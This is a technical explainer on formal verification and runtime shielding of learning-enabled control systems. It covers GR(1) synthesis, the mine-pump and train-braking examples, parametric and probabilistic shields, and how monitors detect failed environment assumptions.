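# Repairing a formally verified learning-enabled system while it runs: which safety and liveness guarantees survive

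## What a proof made before deployment says about a learning-enabled system

A learning-enabled system has at least one component that was trained rather than programmed, such as the policy that steers a robot or the network that interprets its camera images. Before such a system goes into service, engineers can sometimes prove that it will never do certain harmful things and will keep doing certain useful ones. This offline proof rests on assumptions about the surroundings, such as how fast water can rise or which two events never coincide. An assumption can turn out to be false while the system is running, because the surroundings have changed or the engineers had them slightly wrong. Researchers have built methods that repair the system without taking it out of service. All of these methods raise the question of how much of the original proof still holds after the repair, and the answer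 depends on what the proof established.

### Runs, safety and liveness

Verification of this sort cuts time into steps and describes each step by a list of true-or-false variables, such as "the door is open". One setting of all the variables is a state, and an endless sequence of states is a run. A property divides the possible runs into those that satisfy it and those that break it. Linear temporal logic is a common language for writing properties down. It takes the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" and adds operators for time:

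- "Always" (G) means at this step and at every later one. A lift always keeps its doors shut while it moves.
- "Next" (X) means at the following step. Somebody presses the button at a crossing, and one step later the lamp above it lights.
- "Eventually" (F) means now or at some later step, with no deadline. A posted letter eventually arrives.
- "Always eventually" (GF) means that at every step there is still an occurrence to come, so the thing happens infinitely often. The tide comes in.

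Informally, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens or keeps happening. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) defines both exactly. If a run violates a safety property, it does so by some definite step, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. A monitor watching a running system can therefore detect a safety violation but never a liveness violation.

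A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. The requirement that a drone eventually reach its target is a liveness property, but the 2025 survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* classes the requirement that it do so within 30 minutes as a safety property. After 30 minutes, it is clear whether the drone has met the requirement. Some properties combine safety and liveness.

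### Specifications in GR(1)

Given a list of properties, an engineer could write a controller and then check it. Reactive synthesis goes the other way: it computes the controller from the properties, or reports that none exists. For unrestricted linear temporal logic the computation can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which put many practitioners off. Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment of the logic that avoids this blow-up. A GR(1) specification has the following form, where e marks the environment and s the system:

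```
( start_e ∧ G step_e ∧ GF goal_e1 ∧ … ∧ GF goal_em )
    →  ( start_s ∧ G step_s ∧ GF goal_s1 ∧ … ∧ GF goal_sn )
```

The assumptions are to the left of the arrow and the guarantees to the right. Each side consists of a condition on the first state, rules for what may change from one step to the next, and goals that must come true again and again. The condition and rules express safety, and the goals express liveness.

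The lift controller example from Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues shows all the parts. On the environment's side, no button is lit at the start, and a lit button stays lit until the lift reaches that floor, then goes out. The lift starts on the first floor, moves at most one floor per step and does not go up unless somebody has called it. Its recurring goal for each floor is that, always eventually, the button there is unlit or the lift is there. Since a lit button goes out only when the lift arrives, meeting this goal means answering every call.

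To solve a specification with m recurring goals on the left and n on the right, their algorithm needs on the order of mnN² symbolic steps, where N is the number of states. This is polynomial in N, but N doubles with each added variable, so engineers still have reason to use few variables.

### Synthesis as a game

The computation treats the specification as a game between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment sets its variables in any way its step rules allow, and the system then sets its own. A strategy for the system is a rule that determines its move based on the current state, the environment's latest move and, where necessary, a finite memory. A strategy is winning if the system always wins when following it. A specification is realizable when some controller meets the guarantees against every environment that obeys the assumptions, which means the system has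 a winning strategy from the start. The winning region is the set of all states from which the system has a winning strategy.

For safety properties, a backward search computes the winning region. The survey's example is a drone flying between buildings on a grid, in a wind from the southwest. From one cell the drone can fly north or east, but either way the wind can carry it into a building, so the cell is dangerous even though no collision has happened yet. The algorithm marks all such cells, then marks any cell from which the wind can force the drone into a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked cells form the winning region. From each of them, the drone has some action that keeps it in the region whatever the wind does. "The drone is in the winning region" is therefore an inductive invariant, meaning a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted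 step preserves.

Synthesis looks ahead as well as checking each action against the rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The rule forbids only going over the edge, but the winning region also excludes every position and speed from which the car could not brake in time.

Recurring goals make the computation longer. The GR(1) algorithm puts the system's goals in a cycle and finds the states from which the system can reach the current goal in finitely many steps and still be able to pursue the next. The resulting strategy repeats the cycle forever. The system can also win by keeping the play in a part of the game where one of the environment's own recurring goals never comes true again. The assumptions are then false, so the implication holds without the system having achieved its goals. In *How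 to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a football coach who promises a win provided that none of the players gets hurt, and who then injures one of them near the end of the match.

### The mine pump

A small example carries most of these ideas, and it is also the standard test case for repair. A mine fills with water, and a controller decides when to run the pump. Methane sometimes collects in the mine, and pumping in methane risks an explosion. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use two environment variables, high water and methane, and one system variable, the pump. Their specification has four formulas, in which Y ("yesterday") looks one step back:

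```
Guarantee 1:   G( highwater → X pump )
Guarantee 2:   G( methane → X ¬pump )
Assumption 1:  G( (Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater )
Assumption 2:  G( ¬highwater ∨ ¬methane )
```

The pump must be on one step after high water and off one step after methane. In the environment, the water drops below the mark after two consecutive steps of pumping, and methane and high water never occur at the same time.

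A reader can do the synthesis by hand, because the pump's next value depends only on the two readings now.

| High water now | Methane now | Guarantee 1 requires | Guarantee 2 requires | Pump at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | nothing | nothing | free choice |
| yes | no | on | nothing | on |
| no | yes | nothing | off | off |
| yes | yes | on | off | no value will do |

Assumption 2 rules out the last row. Georgescu and colleagues then derive a short controller that switches the pump off if there is methane, switches it on if the water is high, and otherwise leaves it off. The three variables have eight combinations of values, and the winning region consists of the six in which methane and high water do not occur together.

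In the last row, one guarantee requires pumping and the other forbids it, so no controller can satisfy both. Without assumption 2 the specification would be unrealizable, because a single step with both signals raised would force a violation. Georgescu and colleagues say they adopt the assumption for simplicity, and nothing about mines makes it true. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) describe a general risk that engineers may choose assumptions because they make synthesis possible, rather than because they describe the environment where the controller will work. Their example is a controller for a shared data bus, whose specification becomes realizable only when engineers add the assumption that nobody ever locks the bus.

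The table does not use assumption 1, which matters when the engineers also want a liveness guarantee that high water always eventually clears. If the water is high at some step, guarantee 1 requires the pump to be on at the next step. If the water is still high then, the pump must stay on for one more step, after which, by assumption 1, the water goes down. High water therefore lasts at most three steps, as long as both assumptions hold.

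In the simulation that Georgescu and colleagues built, Assumption 1 holds only if a water level of exactly 10 units, the high-water mark, does not count as high. The level never exceeds 18 units, the pump removes 6 units per step, and at most 2 units flow in. Starting from a full mine with the heaviest inflow, two steps of pumping lower the level from 18 to 14 and then to exactly 10. An inflow of 2.5 units or a slightly worn pump would break the assumption.

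### Shields around a trained agent

The hand-made controller is correct but wasteful. It leaves the pump off whenever neither signal is present, although the guarantees also allow the pump to run then. In the simulation, electricity costs four times as much at some hours as at others, so pumping early, while power is cheap, saves money. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, can find such strategies, but it does not ensure that the trained network will respect the guarantees.

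A shield supplies that promise from outside the agent. It is a runtime component that sits between the agent and the world and lets through only actions that keep the system inside the winning region. In the two arrangements Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the shield either comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, or comes after the agent and replaces its chosen action if that action is unsafe. In the mine pump example, a shield would overrule an agent that tried to run the pump when methane is present, but would not interfere while the air is clear and the water low. The proof does not depend on any fact about the network, so it covers a badly trained agent as well as a good one. It is weaker for liveness because, as Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues point out, staying in the winning region keeps every recurring goal achievable, but the shield does not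 make the agent pursue any of them.

The shield works with true-or-false variables, so the agent's water levels and motor commands must be translated into them. Georgescu and colleagues use one function to map each concrete state to values of the environment's variables and another to map each concrete action to values of the system's variables. Alshiekh and colleagues do the same for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Their shield needs only a finite model of how the level can change and whether the level is below 1 litre, between 1 and 99, or above 99. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, the open valve admits up to 2 litres per second, and every valve setting must last at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow would raise the level from 93 to 99.

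The translation also has to be correct. If a neural network supplies the methane reading, the proof covers the reading, not the actual methane level. Translating back into real values can also fail. In *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied an engine controller in which one variable stood for "the fuel-mixture error is below 0.2" and another for "the error is below 0.02". A shield built using only these two variables could make the first false and the second true, which no actual error can satisfy. They fixed this by working out the impossible combinations in advance and excluding them from the game.

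The idea of supervising an undependable component with a dependable one predates shielding and began with changes to running systems. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented Simplex, a technology from Carnegie Mellon University, as a way to modify control software safely while the system runs. Crenshaw (2008) describes a later version, which Lui Sha published in 2001, as switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance controller, so that the system has the features of the high-performance controller and stays as safe as the high-assurance one.

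Shield synthesis computes the supervisor from a specification. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) presents it for hardware designs too complex to verify. One example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller might take in pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, but the shield enforces only three rules: the lights are never green on both roads, all lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never switches from one road to the other without an all-red step in between. The design and shield together must always obey the rules, and the shield must change the design's output as little as possible.

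A controller can keep those three rules whatever the traffic does, for example by always showing red on both roads, so the traffic-light shield needs no assumption about its environment. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning at the AAAI conference in 2018, and their shields did need one, because systems such as tanks and cars have physical dynamics. Computing how early to close a tank's valve requires a model of how fast water flows in, and the proof assumes that this model is correct.

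Current practice still follows this pattern. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) divides the work into an offline phase, which computes the shield from a model and a safety property, and an online phase, which applies it. Their software automates much of the process, but users generally have to supply the model. According to the survey, the best methods now handle models with billions of states, so size is less of an obstacle than it was, but a larger model can still be wrong.

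### A proof with a condition attached

The offline proof establishes that if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold. If an assumption fails during a run, the system satisfies this specification no matter what it does, because an implication with a false premise is true. In their 2014 paper on assumptions, Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight-control system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, a controller that meets the specification may stop serving planes altogether.

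An assumption of the form "always p" is false for the whole run once p fails, even if p holds at every later step. If methane and high water coincide for a single step, the pump controller may run the pump in methane for the rest of the run without violating its specification. A synthesis tool can use this freedom to produce a smaller circuit.

This problem is somewhat less severe in GR(1) games. Under the stricter interpretation that Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues prove for them, the system must obey its own step rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its step rules. The safety guarantees therefore hold until the environment's first violation, and the controller cannot break a rule early in the expectation that the environment will break one later. From that violation on, the proof does not constrain the controller's outputs. Correct behavior before the violation does little for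 a recurring goal, because no finite part of a run can satisfy "always eventually".

The condition also applies to shields. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to construct a shield, the system wins if the world departs from the model. They merge all such states into a single "paradise state", from which the system can no longer lose. This is sensible for computing the shield, which only has to be right in worlds that fit the model; otherwise almost no specification about a physical process would be realizable. But the tank may overflow when the world departs from the model, and that outcome is still a win for the system in the game.

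Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel grant that a controller may still behave sensibly after an assumption fails, but they object that nothing ensures that the guarantees it happens to keep are the ones that matter for safety. To avoid relying on luck, an engineer has to establish a new guarantee for current conditions, and a repair may change three things to get one.

A repair can change the specification, the shield that enforces it, or the learned component. In the mine, for example, the engineer could drop assumption 2 and require pumping only when there is no methane. The new specification has a new winning region, so it needs a new shield, which must take over when the pump may already be running. Retraining the network doesn't affect the shield's proof, because that proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, but anything the engineers had verified about the network directly was proved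 only for the old weights.

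## Proving safety in advance for a range of conditions

An engineer who expects some quantity to change can avoid a later repair by proving the system safe for every value the quantity might take. The system then measures the actual value while running and substitutes it for the variable, and the offline proof still holds unchanged. The quantity is usually physical, such as a braking rate, though engineers can also certify a range of network weights. A wider range covers more possible changes, but the system must then act as if the worst value in the range were the true one, which reduces speed or output unnecessarily when the true value is better.

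*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind for systems that obey differential equations. An expert writes a safety model with unknown quantities and proves it once. The resulting shield becomes less restrictive as measurements come in. The main example is a train that must stop before a fixed point on the line.

### A controller that leaves choices open

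A train that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b stops after v²/(2b) metres. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a braking rate of 0.7 m/s², that is 286 m.

In the simplest version of the model, the controller decides once per cycle, and a cycle lasts at most T seconds. The train is at position x and must not pass position e. The controller has two options:

```
brake at rate b
or
accelerate at rate A, if  x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2b ≤ e
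```

The test checks whether the train could accelerate for a whole cycle and still stop in time. With one-second cycles and an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², a train at 20 m/s passes only if it has about 320 m or more ahead of it. The controller is nondeterministic, meaning that it only lists the permitted choices. A learned agent chooses among them, and the proof covers every sequence of choices it could make.

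Feng and colleagues write the proof in differential dynamic logic, which describes programs that alternate discrete decisions with continuous motion. The inductive invariant is x + v²/2b ≤ e, which means the train can still stop without passing e. Full braking preserves this condition, and the test ensures that acceleration does too. They build a shield by running the same test on each action the agent proposes and substituting full braking for any action that fails it.

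### Unknown quantities and the bounds on them

That proof needs the exact braking rate. In the second version, the agent commands an acceleration u, and the train's real acceleration is θu + φ. Here θ is how strongly the train responds to commands and φ is a constant push or drag. Both are fixed but unknown, so the shield works with bounds on them. If the strongest braking command is B, the train certainly slows at a rate of at least

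```
(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)
```

If θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.1 m/s², a train with B = 1 m/s² has a guaranteed braking rate of 0.7 m/s² and needs 286 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ is at most 0.02 m/s², the guaranteed rate rises to 0.93 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 215 m, so the train can hold its speed for another 71 m before braking.

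Feng and colleagues require that tightening a bound never shrink the set of states the invariant counts as safe, though it may enlarge that set. Without this rule, a better measurement could put a moving train outside the safe set, and the shield might then have no action it can permit. The train model satisfies the rule because a tighter bound can only raise the guaranteed braking rate, and a higher rate shortens the stopping distance.

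### Worn brakes

Suppose the train is 300 m from its limit, still at 20 m/s. With a guaranteed braking rate of 0.7 m/s², it needs 286 m to stop, so it is provably safe. With a guaranteed rate of 0.93 m/s², it needs 215 m, which leaves a larger margin. But if wear has lowered the real braking rate to 0.5 m/s², the train needs 400 m. Even if it brakes fully at once, it passes the limit at 10 m/s and stops 100 m beyond it.

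The offline proof covers every value of θ and φ within the bounds and every run that starts inside the invariant. Tighter bounds leave a smaller set of these values. As long as the true values are in that set, the proof still applies, and the monotone rule keeps the train inside the invariant. Worn brakes put the true value outside the set, so the proof does not apply to this train.

An engineer could prove the model again with a bound of 0.5 m/s², and the new proof would be correct, but it would not help this train, which is 100 m too close to the limit to satisfy the new invariant. The train became unsafe when the distance left was too short for its worn brakes to stop it, whether or not anyone had discovered the wear.

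The method of Feng and colleagues would not adjust to the change, because it replaces a bound only when a new calculation gives a tighter one. If the shield already uses 0.93 m/s², readings from worn brakes imply a looser bound, which the algorithm discards. An engineer who wants to cover this much wear could set the bound at 0.5 m/s² from the start and never refine it. Every train would then have to allow 400 m to brake from 20 m/s, nearly twice the distance that good brakes need.

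### Quantities that change at a known rate

The proof can cover some changes in advance because the engineer knows how fast they can happen. In the third version of the train, the track's slope is unknown and varies with position x. The slope adds f(x) to the train's acceleration, where f never exceeds a known limit F and changes by at most k per metre. A measurement at one place therefore narrows the range of possible values of f nearby, but by less as the train moves farther away.

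In one of the simulations, the train starts at 30 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² on level track, with F = 3 m/s² and k = 0.0025 m/s² per metre. Using F alone, the shield can guarantee only 1 m/s² of braking, so the train needs 450 m to stop. Suppose the shield learns that the slope adds at most 0.5 m/s² at the train's present position. Over the next 450 m, the slope's contribution can rise by at most 1.125 m/s², to 1.625 m/s². The guaranteed braking rate is then 2.375 m/s², and the stopping distance is about 190 m.

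As the train moves, the shield loosens its bound on the slope by k for every metre travelled. The proof still holds because the invariant already includes the largest rise in slope that could occur over the braking distance. While the train brakes, the remaining braking distance shrinks at least as fast as the bound loosens. The same method could in principle cover brake wear if an engineer could state how much strength the brakes can lose per kilometre.

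### Bounds from noisy measurements

A bound computed from measurements with random error holds only with high probability. Feng and colleagues give the system a safety budget ε, the total probability of failure its operators will tolerate. Each time the system computes a bound from measurements, it uses part of this budget. For Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, a bound that may fail with probability 10⁻⁸ needs a margin of about 5.6σ on a single reading. Averaging n readings divides the margin by √n, but older readings come from farther back, where the slope may have been different.

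The best compromise depends on the track and the sensor. One simulation has an irregular track (k = 0.002) and a precise sensor (σ = 0.001 m/s²). The margin on one reading is 0.0056 m/s², while moving 100 m adds 0.2 m/s², so it is better to use the latest readings immediately. Another simulation has a very regular track (k = 0.00001) and a poor sensor (σ = 1 m/s²). The margin on one reading is 5.6 m/s², so a single reading is useless when the engineer already knows that the slope adds at most 2.5 m/s². With 100 readings, the margin drops to 0.56 m/s².

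The choice of when to spend and which readings to combine can itself be learned, because a bad choice only wastes budget. Two restrictions make this sound:

- The learned policy may see which readings exist and where the system took them, but not their values. Otherwise it could take many readings and keep the most flattering one.
- The system may not use a reading again in a later control cycle. Where the train goes next can depend on earlier readings, so reuse would let in the same cherry-picking by a longer route.

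### What the offline proof consists of

From an expert's model, the software generates a list of statements to prove before deployment:

- Whenever the invariant and the bounds hold, the system is safe at that moment.
- One round of control and motion preserves the invariant.
- The controller always has at least one permitted action.
- Tightening a bound never shrinks the set of safe states.
- Every rule for computing a bound from measurements is correct.

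None of these statements involves probability. The case studies included 32 of them. The theorem prover KeYmaera X settled 27 automatically or with a trivial hint, and an experienced user needed less than an hour for each of the other five.

The main theorem is that if the starting state satisfies the assumptions, the bounds and the invariant, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Each new bound is assigned a maximum probability of being false, and these probabilities add up to no more than ε. If all the bounds are true, the ordinary proof applies at every step. The run can be any length because the system stops computing new statistical bounds once it has used up the allowed total, and the agent stays safe with the bounds it already has.

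If a system restarts with a fresh budget for each episode, the probabilities add up. At 10⁻⁷ per episode, the total risk over 10,000 episodes is at most one in a thousand.

### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulation, comparing their adaptive shield with an unshielded agent and with a shield whose bounds never improve. The table gives average returns after training, over three runs. Neither kind of shielded agent ever crashed, so the last column covers only the unshielded agent.

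| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed bounds | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, poor sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

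In the river task, a robot has to find a bridge at night with a lamp that reaches 5 m. With fixed bounds, the robot can never be sure where the bridge is, so it never crosses and loses 0.1 points a step until time runs out. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

In the aircraft task, the other plane may or may not be following the rules of a collision-avoidance system, and a plane that follows them needs a much gentler response. Two independent signs indicate compliance, each with a false-positive probability of 10⁻⁴. The allowed error probability is 10⁻⁷, so one sign is not enough to act on, but two are, because the probability that both are wrong is 10⁻⁸.

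The absence of crashes is less informative than it looks because the simulated worlds were built to satisfy the theorem's conditions. The returns are better evidence that fixed bounds reduce performance considerably and that measurement recovers much of the loss, with computation taking less than 15% of training time. This gain depends on good statistics. On the single hill, a cruder inequality for the measurement error lowered the return to 5.4, no better than with fixed bounds. The budget also has to be small. On the varied tracks with the poor sensor, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to 124 crashes in training, while a budget of 10⁻⁵ led to none.

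Outside a simulation, someone has to show that the theorem's conditions hold. The equations must describe the real system, but when the wheels slide on wet rails, the train's response no longer fits θu + φ for any θ and φ. The measurement errors must follow the stated distribution, and they stop doing so if a sensor becomes noisier in the cold. The unknowns must stay constant, yet they change as the brakes wear. The theorem also covers only safety, so a train that stops and never moves again satisfies it.

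### Estimating probabilities in a fixed state space

Writing down equations of motion takes an expert, and in some systems chance matters more than physics. A common model for these systems is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states and gives the probability of each possible next state for each action in each state. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the engineer knows the finite set of states and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Their system counts transitions while the agent learns, and every 1,000 episodes it re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

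By default, the shield permits an action if some choice of later actions avoids all unsafe states for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it permits the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it. The probability estimates can be intervals. If an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the worst case and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the best case and permits it.

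The robust construction comes from *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026), which computes shields from a fixed set of data, using intervals wide enough to contain all the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tests a related construction. In its tests, the robust shields kept to the safety limit, although they were conservative when data were scarce. Shields built from the single most likely estimate did not keep to the limit.

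The guarantee during learning is much weaker than the one for the train, partly because only one of the estimators that Brorholt and colleagues compare has a confidence guarantee for finite data. They use a different estimator by default because it needs less data.

Second, the agent takes a random action 5% of the time, and these actions bypass the shield. The bypass is deliberate, because a cautious shield blocks unexplored actions as well as dangerous ones. When Brorholt and colleagues limited the random actions to permitted ones, the agent stopped trying new actions once it had an acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better routes. The design therefore allows some accidents during learning, and the aim is to keep them few.

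Third, limiting the risk from each state does not limit the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield cannot always enforce a limit on the whole run's risk and also leave alone every agent that stays within it, even when the probabilities are known exactly. In the paper's example, the agent may die with probability at most 0.5. Chance sends it to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a safe action and a fatal one. An agent that takes the fatal action in only one of the two states is within the limit. A shield that never interferes with such agents must therefore permit the fatal action in both states, but then an agent that chooses it in both is certain to die. Heck and colleagues also construct shields that do enforce the limit, by tracking the run so far and accepting some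 unnecessary interference.

The results of Brorholt and colleagues reflect these limits. In an environment where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the adaptive shield. In an aircraft environment, the shielded policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, above the 5% target, because the shield mostly had to use its fallback. Safety can also depend on how many steps the shield looks ahead. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and one that offers a higher reward but carries a risk of slipping at each of its 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and ended up unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, but with 100 steps it took the safe road every time.

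Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment does not change. When it does, estimating probabilities from counts goes wrong. Suppose a robot slips on 2% of its first 9,000 moves across a floor, then on 10% of the next 1,000 because the floor is wet. The overall count gives a slip rate of 2.8%, with a narrow interval around it. The error is worse for an event missing from the engineer's list of possible transitions, because its estimated probability stays at zero however often it happens.

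### Preparing alternatives before deployment

Engineers can also prepare several complete controllers and let the system choose among them while it runs. *Near-Optimal Reactive Synthesis Incorporating Runtime Information* (Bharadwaj, Vinod and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach because synthesizing a new strategy is too slow for real-time use. The method computes strategies for a set of representative scenarios in advance and switches between them in a way that preserves all the safety and liveness goals. In one example, a robot receives updates about where its destination is likely to be. These updates affect only how well each strategy performs. All the strategies meet the same specification, so the offline proof covers every switch, but only while the environment satisfies the proof's assumptions.

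To prepare for that, an engineer could write repaired specifications in advance for the assumptions that seem most likely to fail. In the mine, this could mean keeping a second shield ready in case methane and high water coincide. The shared data bus, whose specification assumes that nobody ever locks it, has several possible repairs. Georgescu and colleagues discuss three:

- Drop the assumption, and also drop the guarantee that nobody gets access while the bus is locked.
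- Assume only that the bus is never locked while somebody has access.
- Assume only that the bus always eventually becomes unlocked.

The second and third keep all the original guarantees. Georgescu and colleagues search for such repairs after a violation, but an engineer could run the search before deployment on a hypothetical violation.

Preparing the repairs in advance still leaves open which one to use. If somebody locks the bus for one step while nobody has access, all three repairs fit what happened. The third assumes a liveness property, so no later observation could show that it was the wrong choice.

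The number of cases also grows quickly with the number of assumptions. Two assumptions can fail in three combinations, and 20 can fail in more than a million, before counting the different ways to weaken each one. Engineers can prepare only for the few cases they think likely. An earlier method by Fulton and Platzer, as Feng and colleagues describe it, starts from a finite set of plausible models and discards those that observations contradict. Like a tightening bound, this is safe as long as the set contains the true model. If observations contradict every model, the system has no prepared fallback, and a person or program has to rewrite the assumptions.

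## Detecting that an assumption has failed, and acting until the repair is ready

The system has to detect that an assumption is false before anyone can rewrite it. A runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the system, does this by comparing the values of the variables with the assumptions at each step. How soon it can report a failure depends on the form of the assumption, and for assumptions that an event will keep recurring, it can never report one with certainty.

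### Broken step rules

Checking a step rule takes little data because the rule relates only neighbouring steps. The robot monitor in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) uses the robot's action and the environment's variables before and after it, and a constraint solver returns every rule that this combination breaks. In the mine, checking assumption 2 (methane and high water never coincide) requires only the current readings. Checking assumption 1 (two steps of pumping bring the water below the mark) also requires the pump's previous setting, so the monitor has to store one extra bit.

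The monitor reports a broken step rule at the first bad step, which can still be too late. When methane and high water coincide, the system has not yet broken a guarantee, but it will break one at the next step whether or not the pump runs. Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *Runtime Consultants*, note that an alert may arrive after the harm is done. They propose a program that recommends the best next actions at every step, like a car's navigation system. Its recommendations cover both safety and liveness, but the system does not have to follow them.

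### Recurring assumptions and time limits

The mine needs a recurring assumption once engineers have dropped assumption 2 and want high water always eventually to clear. Georgescu and colleagues found this goal unrealizable at first, because methane could stay in the mine forever and the pump could then never run. They added an assumption:

```
GF( ¬methane ∧ X ¬methane )
```

It means that there will always eventually be two methane-free steps in a row. However long the methane has lasted, it may still clear at the next step. Georgescu and colleagues therefore have their monitor issue a warning when no such pair has occurred for a long time, but the warning does not immediately trigger a repair.

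*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that in GR(1), a broken recurring assumption does not release the system from its safety guarantees, so an undetected failure of this kind does limited damage. For example, if the methane never clears, the mine stays flooded, but the pump still does not run while methane is present.

Engineers who want a definite verdict can set a time limit. For example, they might assume that whenever there is methane, two consecutive methane-free steps follow within 50 steps. This is a safety property, so a monitor can report the first violation. It also supports a stronger guarantee, that high water clears within 53 steps instead of at some unspecified time. But the assumption is also stronger, so it can fail when the original one holds.

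The methane model in Georgescu and colleagues' simulation gives an idea of how often a time limit raises a false alarm. At each step, methane that is present clears with probability 1/4, and methane that is absent appears with probability 1/6. With a limit of 20 steps, about 1.5% of the waits for two clear steps exceed the limit, causing a false alarm roughly every 800 steps. With a limit of 50, false alarms come roughly every 600,000 steps, but a real failure goes unreported for 50 steps. In this model, any fixed limit will eventually be exceeded with probability 1, even though the recurring assumption holds with probability 1. An alarm from a time limit is therefore a reason to investigate, but the original assumption may still be true, in which case the offline proof still applies.

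A time limit is easier to defend when it comes from knowledge of the environment. Henzinger and Saraç show in *Monitorability Under Assumptions* how such knowledge can make an otherwise unmonitorable property monitorable. For example, if a ventilation system is known to clear the mine within 30 steps, a longer wait means that something has broken.

Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, do without a limit and compute a score between 0 and 1. The score returns to 1 whenever the awaited event occurs, and at every step without the event it shrinks by a fraction α. Each occurrence also multiplies α by a constant λ below 1, so the score falls more slowly the more often the event has occurred. Suppose the gaps between occurrences never exceed n steps. After k occurrences, the score stays at or above

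```
(1 − λᵏα₀)ⁿ
```

where α₀ is the starting value of α. This bound approaches 1 as k grows. If the event stops occurring, α stays fixed and the score falls towards 0. The monitor does not need to know n.

The score converges to the right answer, but nobody can say how long that will take. A failure takes much longer to show in the score when it follows a long record of good behaviour. With α₀ = 0.2 and λ = 0.9, the score takes about 28 steps to halve if the event stops after 20 occurrences, and about 130,000 steps if it stops after 100.

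Krishna and colleagues use these scores to choose among precomputed strategies, one for each subset of the recurring assumptions. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot must keep visiting every room, provided every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut permanently, the scores make the robot more and more likely to use the strategy that visits the rooms it can still reach. No repair is necessary, and every strategy stays inside the winning region of the original specification. The choice settled within a few hundred steps in all their benchmarks, although in theory it can take exponentially long. Their proof requires that the robot's actions do not affect which doors keep opening, as long as the robot does not block them.

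### Three causes of an alarm

An alarm shows only that the logical variables took values that an assumption excludes. This can happen for several reasons:

- **The environment changed.** Methane really did enter the mine while the water was high. Assumption 2 is false, and someone should repair the specification.
- **The sensor or perception network misread the environment.** A network that looks for gas in camera images took dust for methane. Assumption 2 is still true.
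- **The mapping to logical variables was too coarse.** If the mapping counts a level of exactly 10 units as high, assumption 1 can fail even though the mine works just as the engineers expected. They can move the threshold, or add a variable for "full" and assume that two steps are enough unless the mine was full.

Repairing the specification after a misreading changes a true formula to fit a false observation and leaves the fault in the network uncorrected. In the mine, the repair would drop assumption 2 and require pumping only when there is no methane reading. If the network then keeps giving false methane readings, the pump stays off and the mine floods, even though the system satisfies its repaired specification at every step.

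The mistake is also hard to discover afterwards, because the repaired assumption is weaker than the original and permits everything the original permitted. Correct readings will never violate it, and no later alarm will show that the repair was unnecessary.

Even an accurate network can soon trigger such a repair. Suppose it reports false methane at one step in 1,000, and the water is high a tenth of the time. A false methane reading then coincides with high water about once in 10,000 steps, which is less than three hours at one step per second. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the network misses real methane while the water is high, the readings satisfy every assumption, so there is no alarm and the shield makes the pump run.

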